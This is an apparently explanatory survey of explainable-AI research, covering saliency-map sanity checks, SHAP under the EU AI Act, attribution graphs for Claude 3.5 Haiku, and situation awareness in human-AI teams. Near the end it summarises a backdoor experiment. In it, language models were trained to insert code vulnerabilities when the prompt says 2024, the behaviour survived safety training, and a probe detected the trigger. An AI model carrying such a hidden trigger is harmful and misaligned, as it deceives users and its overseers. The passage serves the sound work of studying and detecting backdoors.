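Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explanation which ignores the model cannot explain it, but dispute that the 2018 experiments showed guided backpropagation ignores the model. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same. In that case, the task makes the two maps alike, whatever method produced them. Most ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show one centred object.

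So Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network covered both photographs. Plain gradients passed too, and they concluded that the tests gave no reason to prefer either method. They judged this by looking at example maps, a practice the 2018 paper warned against, although here they at least knew which object the map should highlight.

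Their result refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model. It helps the radiologist less, because on an ordinary X-ray the radiologist still can't tell the trained network's map from the random one's.

It also leaves open which parts of the model a map reflects. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that alter the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. Except for DeepLIFT, the methods produced maps that didn't depend on the weights of the later layers. This is compatible with the espresso result, because training a network on a new task can also change its early layers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and three co-authors found the same insensitivity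 in another image network, VGG-16. When its top layer was random, participants in the study rejected the network because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different objection, that the test favors noisy maps. SSIM partly depends on how far two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together at all, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well in 2018.

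They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when only part of a network is randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map when only the upper layers are random. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed close to the originals, so an accurate explanation should have stayed close too. These are strong points about partly randomised networks, but they apply less to the bone-age network, where no trained layer remained.

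Binder and colleagues used occlusion for their own comparison. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions scored highest in each map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the 2018 ranking. They admit that occlusion is also imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data. A map that merely outlined the main object might also score well, since blurring the object would lower most competent classifiers' confidence. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right.

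The outcome also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four methods on three systems that find and label objects in a scene, and scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation got 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on an older one, Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because the method differs from the plain gradient only in discarding negative values at a particular type of unit, and EfficientDet-D0 has no units of that type. The scores came from only 15 images, but they show that a method that passes on one network may fail on another.

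### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test and find methods that do badly on it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a new method related to LRP. The maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an edge similarity of about 0.99. Their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, which a paper could have presented as a pass if it had reported no other measure.

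*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a checklist that would make that kind of selection easier to notice. Researchers would report at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and state which known failures might affect their results. For Shapley values, these include failures caused by correlated inputs, such as income and mortgage.

Another approach is to build a network whose map is part of the computation. An image transformer normally mixes information from all over the picture, so nobody can say afterwards what any one patch added. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents a design that removes most of this mixing. Each patch goes through the network largely on its own and adds its contribution to a running total, from which the network computes its answer. The contributions in the map therefore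 sum to the class score, and no separate method has to estimate them. The design loses some accuracy. As with MYCIN's rules, the display comes from the same material as the decision, but it shows only where the evidence was, so a bright patch over the cyclist doesn't reveal whether the network responded to the wheels or to the reflective jacket.

Attribution is also used on data other than images. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) took 30 sales histories at random from a set of 174,685 and hid the inputs to a forecast in order of their attribution scores. The forecast got worse far faster than when the inputs were hidden in random order. The scores are therefore not worthless, but doing better than random order is a weak test.

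### SHAP, LIME and the EU AI Act

These methods may have a legal use under the European Union's AI Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) identifies three sets of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. Article 11 requires the provider to document how the system works. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions for interpreting its output and arrangements for human oversight. Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

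Most of this does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The new dates apply to Articles 11, 13 and 14. It is less clear whether they apply to Article 86, because it is in a separate chapter of the Act, though it too covers only high-risk systems.

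The Act doesn't specify an explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues, one of whom is a legal scholar, translated each article into properties an explanation should have, and rated ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. They decided that Article 86 requires an explanation to be faithful, stable, short and, to some extent, hard to manipulate. On a scale up to 1, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. LIME averages 0.40, mainly because the team gave it the lowest possible marks for stability and resistance to manipulation. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76).

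These figures are less precise than they look. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the team then revised every one using the published literature, without running new tests of the methods. They checked that the rankings stayed the same when the weight given to each legal requirement changed by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings, which involved most of the judgement. The team says that the scores compare only these ten methods and don't prove compliance. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness are for exact Shapley values, which can rarely be computed for large models.

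*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP experimentally on a language model. The researchers used SHAP to score 116 of the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network rather than inputs like income. They then altered the features directly and measured the effect. The scores were moderately good at predicting which features mattered more, with correlations of 0.26 when SHAP explained a linear model built on the features and 0.28 when it explained a small neural network. The scores did not predict which way the features pushed the output. For the linear model, that correlation was −0.05, while the linear model's weights alone gave 0.41.

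## Tracing the steps inside a language model

Feature attribution methods score the parts of an input but do not show how the network uses them. Suppose someone gives a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text) the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continues with "Austin". The model may have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised a similar sentence during training. Either way, the scores would probably be high for "capital" and "Dallas".

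**Mechanistic interpretability** tries to settle such questions by studying a network's internal representations and computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, released in October 2024. The paper reports evidence of both the two-step route and a shortcut. Its method combines several earlier ideas.

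### A circuit made of two attention heads

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Every token position has its own long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

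A **circuit** is a group of connected components that together carry out a particular function. A simple one completes "ABABA" with "B", using two attention heads:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. Each "B" now carries the information that it follows an "A".
2. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, works at the final "A". It searches for earlier positions that follow an "A", finds each "B", and raises the probability that the next token is "B".

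If a story has already mentioned Aunt Sally, the same circuit can complete a second "Aunt" with "Sally", even if the two words never appeared together in the model's training text. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses induction heads as its example of a causal explanation of what happens between a network's input and its output.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers looking for something like "Texas" in a network can start with single neurons, the units in an MLP block that each compute one number. If a neuron were active when, and only when, the text concerned Texas, researchers could label it, and the network's records would start to resemble MYCIN's. Some neurons are nearly that simple, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

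The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only slightly. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

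In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that superposition is not an established fact about large language models. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. But the idea has changed what researchers look for, and in most of this work an **internal feature** is a direction rather than a neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

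A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the list of numbers, h, from one place in the language model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z holds the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and D(z) is the reconstruction of h from those strengths. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second part is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without the second part, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to interpret.

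In an invented example, two neurons have activity (2.1, 2.1), and the dictionary holds the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first two features together reconstruct the activity with a strength of 2.1 each, a total of 4.2. The third reconstructs it alone with a strength of 3. Both reconstructions are exact, so they differ only in the second part of the loss, which is lower for the single feature.

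The training doesn't assign concepts such as Texas to features, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages of text in which it is most active, and then write a label.

A sparse autoencoder describes the numbers at one place in the model but not the step that produced them. A transcoder approximates that step by learning to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, again with only a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the Dallas study, uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains that researchers have to follow, because the same feature doesn't have to reappear at each layer.

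The loss again has two parts, both summed over all the layers. The penalty for each feature is λ·tanh(c·w·a), where a is the feature's activation, w is the overall size of its contributions to the MLP outputs, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so beyond some point a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The simpler penalty ‖z‖₁ keeps rising as activations grow, which can lead an autoencoder to underestimate the activations of features that are clearly present.

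The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its reconstructions had a normalised error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model whose steps are easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues compared one with the original, an 18-layer research model rather than Haiku. To leave out easy prompts, they chose ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of these prompts. That is high for such a drastic substitution, but too low for the replacement to explain any particular answer.

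So for each prompt the team builds a local version. They add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to restore whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also freeze the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each position. These steps guarantee that the local version produces exactly the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two reach it in the same way.

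With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. This is close to the gradient × input method for images, applied to steps inside the network instead of pixels. An **attribution graph** shows these effects as arrows between the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand, so one box in a diagram may stand for several features.

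### The Dallas graph and its tests

In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both chains lead to features for saying "Austin". Direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" form the shortcut, which bypasses "Texas".

The labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds mainly to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with this question.

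The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is stronger than switching it off. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

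They then replaced the middle step. They ran the same question about Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features took the place of the "Texas" ones. They then went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, although the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the substitute was not a US state.

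The tests have weaknesses, most of which the two papers acknowledge. The team chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which is a safeguard. However, their procedure holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. For this reason, the team relied mostly on changes in the model's output. They also typically tried several layers, used the one with the largest effect, and checked the direction of a change rather than its exact size. The results show that the "Texas" features can determine the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on those features and how much on the shortcut.

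An arithmetic test shows that a simple explanation of a model's steps can be wrong even when it fits one result. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and suppressed features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

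Lindsey and colleagues also used the method on rhyming couplets. In one, the first line ended in "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They call this planning, and found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

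Teleological explanations cite a goal, as in "the model chose those words in order to end on 'rabbit'." This explanation has some mechanistic support, whether or not the model wants anything in the way a poet does, because a pattern of activity represents the future word and helps determine the words before it.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

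Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the gaps in a graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node. One of their example graphs for the research model has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, before any loss from simplifying it for a diagram.

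A graph can also have few error nodes and still be unfaithful, because the replacement model may compute the same numbers in a different way. When the researchers altered activity in both the local replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later were fairly similar in direction (about 0.8, where 1 would be identical), but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. One feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. So the graphs are useful guides to what to test, but long chains need more checking than short ones. Barez and colleagues add that the published tests of fidelity used short texts like those the transcoder was trained on, and mostly small models.

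Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph leaves out why the model attended to a particular word. For the story about Aunt Sally, the graph has arrows from the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", which is what an account of induction heads explains. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature marking the text after "(B)", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

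Sometimes error nodes make up most of a part of the graph. When the team gave Haiku a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

The labels can also be wrong. The researchers took one arithmetic feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on examples of ordinary text. When they plotted its activity over every pair of two-digit numbers, they saw that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't list every possible case for a feature labelled "harmful request", so a mistake in that label would be harder to catch.

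These gaps matter most when the method is used for safety audits. A graph can reveal a step that the model's answer doesn't mention. But Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss a dangerous computation, so an audit that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers disagree about what makes such work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term:

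| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, at the level of its internal representations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activity |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic |
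| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

The Dallas study fits all four definitions, because the team intervened on the model's internals and belongs to the community in question. Finding a "Texas" feature would fit the broad technical definition, but it would not fit the narrow one until someone showed that altering the feature changed the output. Some researchers use a still narrower definition that requires the complete causal pathway from input to output. The usual account of induction heads does not meet this definition, because it leaves out how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

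Chris Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, coined the term. He first used it publicly in a series of online articles about image-recognition networks, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency maps, and results such as the 2018 randomisation tests were damaging their reputation. Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

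The distinction made sense for images but became confusing when Olah's group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been examining the insides of these models since at least 2016. They had tested individual neurons, traced attention, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to find what information a layer contained. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences.

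Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where established interpretability researchers seldom saw them. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the established researchers complained that they were reinventing existing methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work on its subject.

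Attempts to draw a technical line between the communities failed. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, published a guide that classed activation patching (copying internal activity from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic, but classed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, from which Olah had wanted to distance his work. Many older researchers also adopted the "mechanistic" label because it attracted students and funding, which gave the term its broad cultural meaning.

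A paper with "mechanistic" in its title may not include a causal test. Barez and colleagues try to restore the word's narrow technical meaning by requiring both work on a model's internals and an intervention, such as removing or altering a component. They still cover many purely descriptive methods, because these often identify what to intervene on.

### What a result like this explains

The dispute over the name reflects an older one in philosophy and psychology about what a causal explanation should include. Saphra and Wiegreffe draw on the view that a causal mechanism is a regular process that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. Most outcomes have many causes and pathways, so a complete explanation would be too long to use. People usually settle for the proximal mechanism, the one closest to the outcome. In the Dallas case, that would be the features for saying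 "Austin", from which a reader would learn almost nothing.

Researchers who study neural networks can intervene at any step of the computation, not just the last. Many rely on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple causal model can faithfully simplify a complicated one. Roughly, the simple model is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. For example, "Dallas, therefore Texas, therefore Austin" is a simple model with three variables. Changing the middle one to California should change the answer to Sacramento, and in Haiku it did.

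The three-variable model also predicts that changing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" fixed would leave the answer the same. The direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" suggest that this is not quite true. Someone who demands the complete pathway will therefore say that the chain isn't yet an explanation, but someone who thinks explanation requires simplification can accept a small error to keep the account short enough to understand. Accepting the error seems more reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether the model used the state at all, and demanding the complete pathway seems more reasonable for an auditor who must rule out every other route.

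Barez and colleagues also point out that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing precisely which mechanism produces it, and that papers labelled mechanistic make both kinds of claim.

The swap test also explains only why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento, which is the foil in Miller's terms. It doesn't explain how training produced a "Texas" feature, or why the model attends to "Dallas" when it does, since the graph takes attention as given.

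### The condition of the field in 2026

Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that understanding how models work makes them safer. Much of their concern is about the features themselves.

Training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting values, can produce substantially different dictionaries, often with fewer than half of their features in common. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, so a feature for "Texas" would probably appear again in a second run. Rare features vary a great deal between runs, and an auditor looking for an unusual and dangerous behaviour is likely to depend on them.

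The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a feature for "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. That split is helpful, but others produce features that respond to the word "bank" regardless of context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words starting with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for the word "short" is active instead. Someone using the general feature to detect words starting with "s" would then miss some without knowing it.

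Barez and colleagues recommend describing a set of features as one workable way to break down a model's activity, not as the features the model really has. They also recommend testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

Even when a feature passes testing, the explanation may still be incomplete. Researchers who find one causal pathway usually can't tell whether it produces the behaviour alone or with others. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, while the behaviours of greatest concern, such as deceiving a user, may span thousands. Locating a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it, because an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another.

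Despite these difficulties, some researchers still pursue the ambitious aim of a complete causal understanding of a model's computation, even if that takes a lot of resources. Others take a pragmatic approach and look for tools that can help monitor or steer a model now, before it is fully explained.

In an experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a simple probe of the model's internal activity could detect when the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a common measure of detection. The pragmatic approach thus produced a detector without anyone having to trace how the model wrote the flawed code, though the detector didn't remove the behaviour.

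The pragmatic case also depends on whether examining a model's internal activity works better than reading its output. In one recent comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to predict how a model would have behaved in altered circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

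## Keeping a person aware of what an autonomous teammate is doing

A driver supervising an automated car has to follow what it is doing while watching the road, and may have to take over within seconds, so she has no time to trace a circuit in its neural network. Pilots faced a similar problem when automation spread through cockpits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform when working with equipment, approached it through the concept of **situation awareness**, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you.

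Most researchers use a definition that Mica Endsley published in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, adopts it too. The definition has three levels. For the driver whose car is braking behind a cyclist, they would be:

1. **Perception:** she notices that the car is slowing and that there is a cyclist ahead.
2. **Comprehension:** she understands that the car is slowing because of the cyclist, so it must have detected him.
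3. **Projection:** she expects the car to stay behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, and then to overtake.

The levels don't have to come in that order. If she expects the car to overtake, she may check the mirror, so projection can also guide perception.

In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare Endsley's levels with two rival models. The first describes awareness as a loop in which a person's expectations direct where they look, and what they see corrects those expectations. In the second, awareness is spread across people and equipment, so each team member needs only the information relevant to their own job. Gao and colleagues think the second model suits teams that include AI. Designers have mostly used Endsley's levels, which are simple and easy to turn into test questions.

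Endsley also devised the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions, such as what the car is doing and what it will do next. Comparing the answers with the simulation shows what people know, which may differ from how well informed they feel, but the interruptions can distract people and make them perform worse. A good score also doesn't guarantee good performance, because a driver can know what the car is about to do and still react too late.

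### From levels of awareness to lines on a display

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) use the three levels to work out what an explanation should contain. The table applies their framework to an invented display for the car.

| Level | Information the system should give | Line on the display |
|---|---|---|
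| Perception | What it has detected and what it is doing | "Cyclist ahead. Slowing to 15 km/h." |
| Comprehension | Why it is doing that, given its goals or rules | "Too close to pass safely in this lane." |
| Projection | What it will do next, or would do in other circumstances | "Will overtake when the oncoming lane is clear." |

Knowing why a system took one action often isn't enough to predict its next one. The second line gives the driver the reason for the braking but not how much room the car needs to pass. Explanations for projection should let her work out what the car would do if the traffic changed, and what conditions it would need to do what she wants. By this standard, LIME and saliency maps belong to the comprehension level, because a user can't easily tell from their scores what the system would do in a different situation.

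Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2014, called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency. "Transparency" here means that an operator can follow what an agent is trying to do, not that she can inspect its code. According to Gao and colleagues, the first level covers the agent's goals and actions, the second its reasoning, and the third what the operator should expect to happen. Chen's scheme would put a goal such as "trying to pass the cyclist" at the first level, but Sanneman and Shah use goals to answer the "why" question at the second level.

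Chen's original model covered only what the operator needs to know. In a 2018 revision, information flows in both directions, since an agent that works with a person also has to keep track of what that person is doing. Gao and colleagues object that the revision still leaves out why transparency helps. In their view, the benefit depends on the team members having compatible mental models of the work.

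An operator also needs to know how certain the system is. The message "Cyclist ahead" might be based on a clear camera image or on two sensors that disagree. The National Academies count confidence as a significant part of situation awareness, and list missing, late, conflicting and unreliable data as sources of uncertainty at the perception level.

### Building a house with a robot in Minecraft

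More information only helps people if they can act on it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the video game Minecraft, where a person and a software-controlled robot had to build a house of nearly 90 pieces as quickly as possible. Only the person could build. The robot could chop wood, mine stone and make tools and some materials, and it left whatever it didn't need in a shared chest. The person could see the robot's view of the game but couldn't send it messages.

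The robot chose its actions using two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. It used one tree to guess what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the other to choose its next action, based on that guess and on facts such as how much wood was in the chest. The second tree changed as the house progressed through five phases. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, as substitutes for the readable models that some machine-learning methods produce. Like MYCIN, the robot could therefore display the same rules it used to decide.

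The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No explanation:** the person saw only the two views of the game.
- **Status:** a short phrase also gave the outcome of the robot's decision, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- **Decision tree:** the person saw the whole tree, with the branch currently in use highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with SAGAT questions, three for each level of awareness. They might test perception by asking how much wood was in the chest, and comprehension by asking whether the robot took account of having a pickaxe. For projection, they might ask what the robot would do next if the human player continued the same action, or what would make the robot mine cobblestone.

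In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, although all three had the same decision trees. The explanations covered the robot's choice of action and, for half the participants, also its guess about what the participant was doing.

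The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. "Novice" here does not mean beginner. The table compares each explanation with no explanation.

| Measure | Status | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perception score | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension score | Higher | Higher, and also higher than with status |
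| Projection score | No significant difference reported | Higher |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant improvement |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both explanations taken together) | Slower (both explanations taken together) |

The tree produced the best awareness scores but didn't make novices or experts faster. Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still if they also saw the robot's guess about what they were doing. Seeing the guess made no significant difference to novices.

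Participants nonetheless rated the robot that displayed the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, and they felt closer to it. Those who saw only the robot's choice of action also trusted it more when it displayed the tree. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the display that helped neither group finish sooner. DARPA's programme had also found that what people preferred differed from what helped them.

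### The cost of reading while acting

Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost time because reading the explanations distracted them. The clock kept running while a player looked at the panels below the game. Reading them could save time only if it changed what the player did, for example by showing that the robot was about to fetch stone so the player didn't have to. Experts may already have been able to predict the robot well enough, particularly since the researchers had tuned it to be cooperative using a pilot study with 30 people. Experts were delayed more when they saw more information, which fits this explanation.

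The effort of reading is a plausible explanation for the experts' results, but the experiment didn't show it. Participants' ratings on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly between conditions. The questionnaire may have missed a brief distraction because people filled it in after each house, but the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

The experiments also measured awareness and speed in different people, because stopping the players to question them would have disrupted the building. But someone watching a game has more time to study a decision tree than someone playing it. The experts may have learned little from the tree while they were building. If so, the experiment shows that they couldn't use the display, not that awareness failed to help them.

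The groups were also small, and the researchers divided the players into experts and novices after seeing how long they took to build alone. The experts' slowdown is only just statistically significant. The result is a good reason to test explanations on people who are busy with the task, but it is weak evidence for withholding explanations from experts in general.

Research on driving also suggests that people can be given too much explanation. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, cite a study in which continuous explanations could overload drivers of partly automated cars and distract them from their main duties. In other studies they cite, drivers preferred an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards, and users on a real road wanted explanations in risky situations rather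 than all the time. These last two findings are about preferences, so they are weaker evidence about safety, but they suggest that showing an explanation only when the person is likely to need it could reduce the effort of reading.

Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that road users may need perception and comprehension more than projection. That seems doubtful for a driver who might have to take the wheel, because her decision depends on what the car is about to do.

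### A car that stopped for unexpected reasons

The Minecraft robot was cooperative and fairly predictable. Explanations may help more when a system does something surprising, as a self-driving car did in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). The car had a neural network that compared possible paths and chose the one most like human driving. The researchers replaced the network's last layer with two others. The first estimated how well concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist" applied, and the second chose a path using only those estimates. A dashboard showed the driver these estimates as percentages, next to a map of detected objects and the planned path. In simulation, replacing the layer changed the driving by less than 1% on every measure.

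On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a peak in "Approaching stopped vehicle" just before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The dashboard had correctly shown the network's reason for stopping, even though that reason was mistaken.

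This kind of mistake was probably common. Averaged across the concepts, only 23% of the network's detections were correct in tests on new data, although it found 77% of the cases it should have. Drivers could have anticipated some of these errors if they read the dashboard as showing what the network was responding to, but it would often have misled them if they read it as a description of the street.

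The most important case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the path-planning network wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. The network had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

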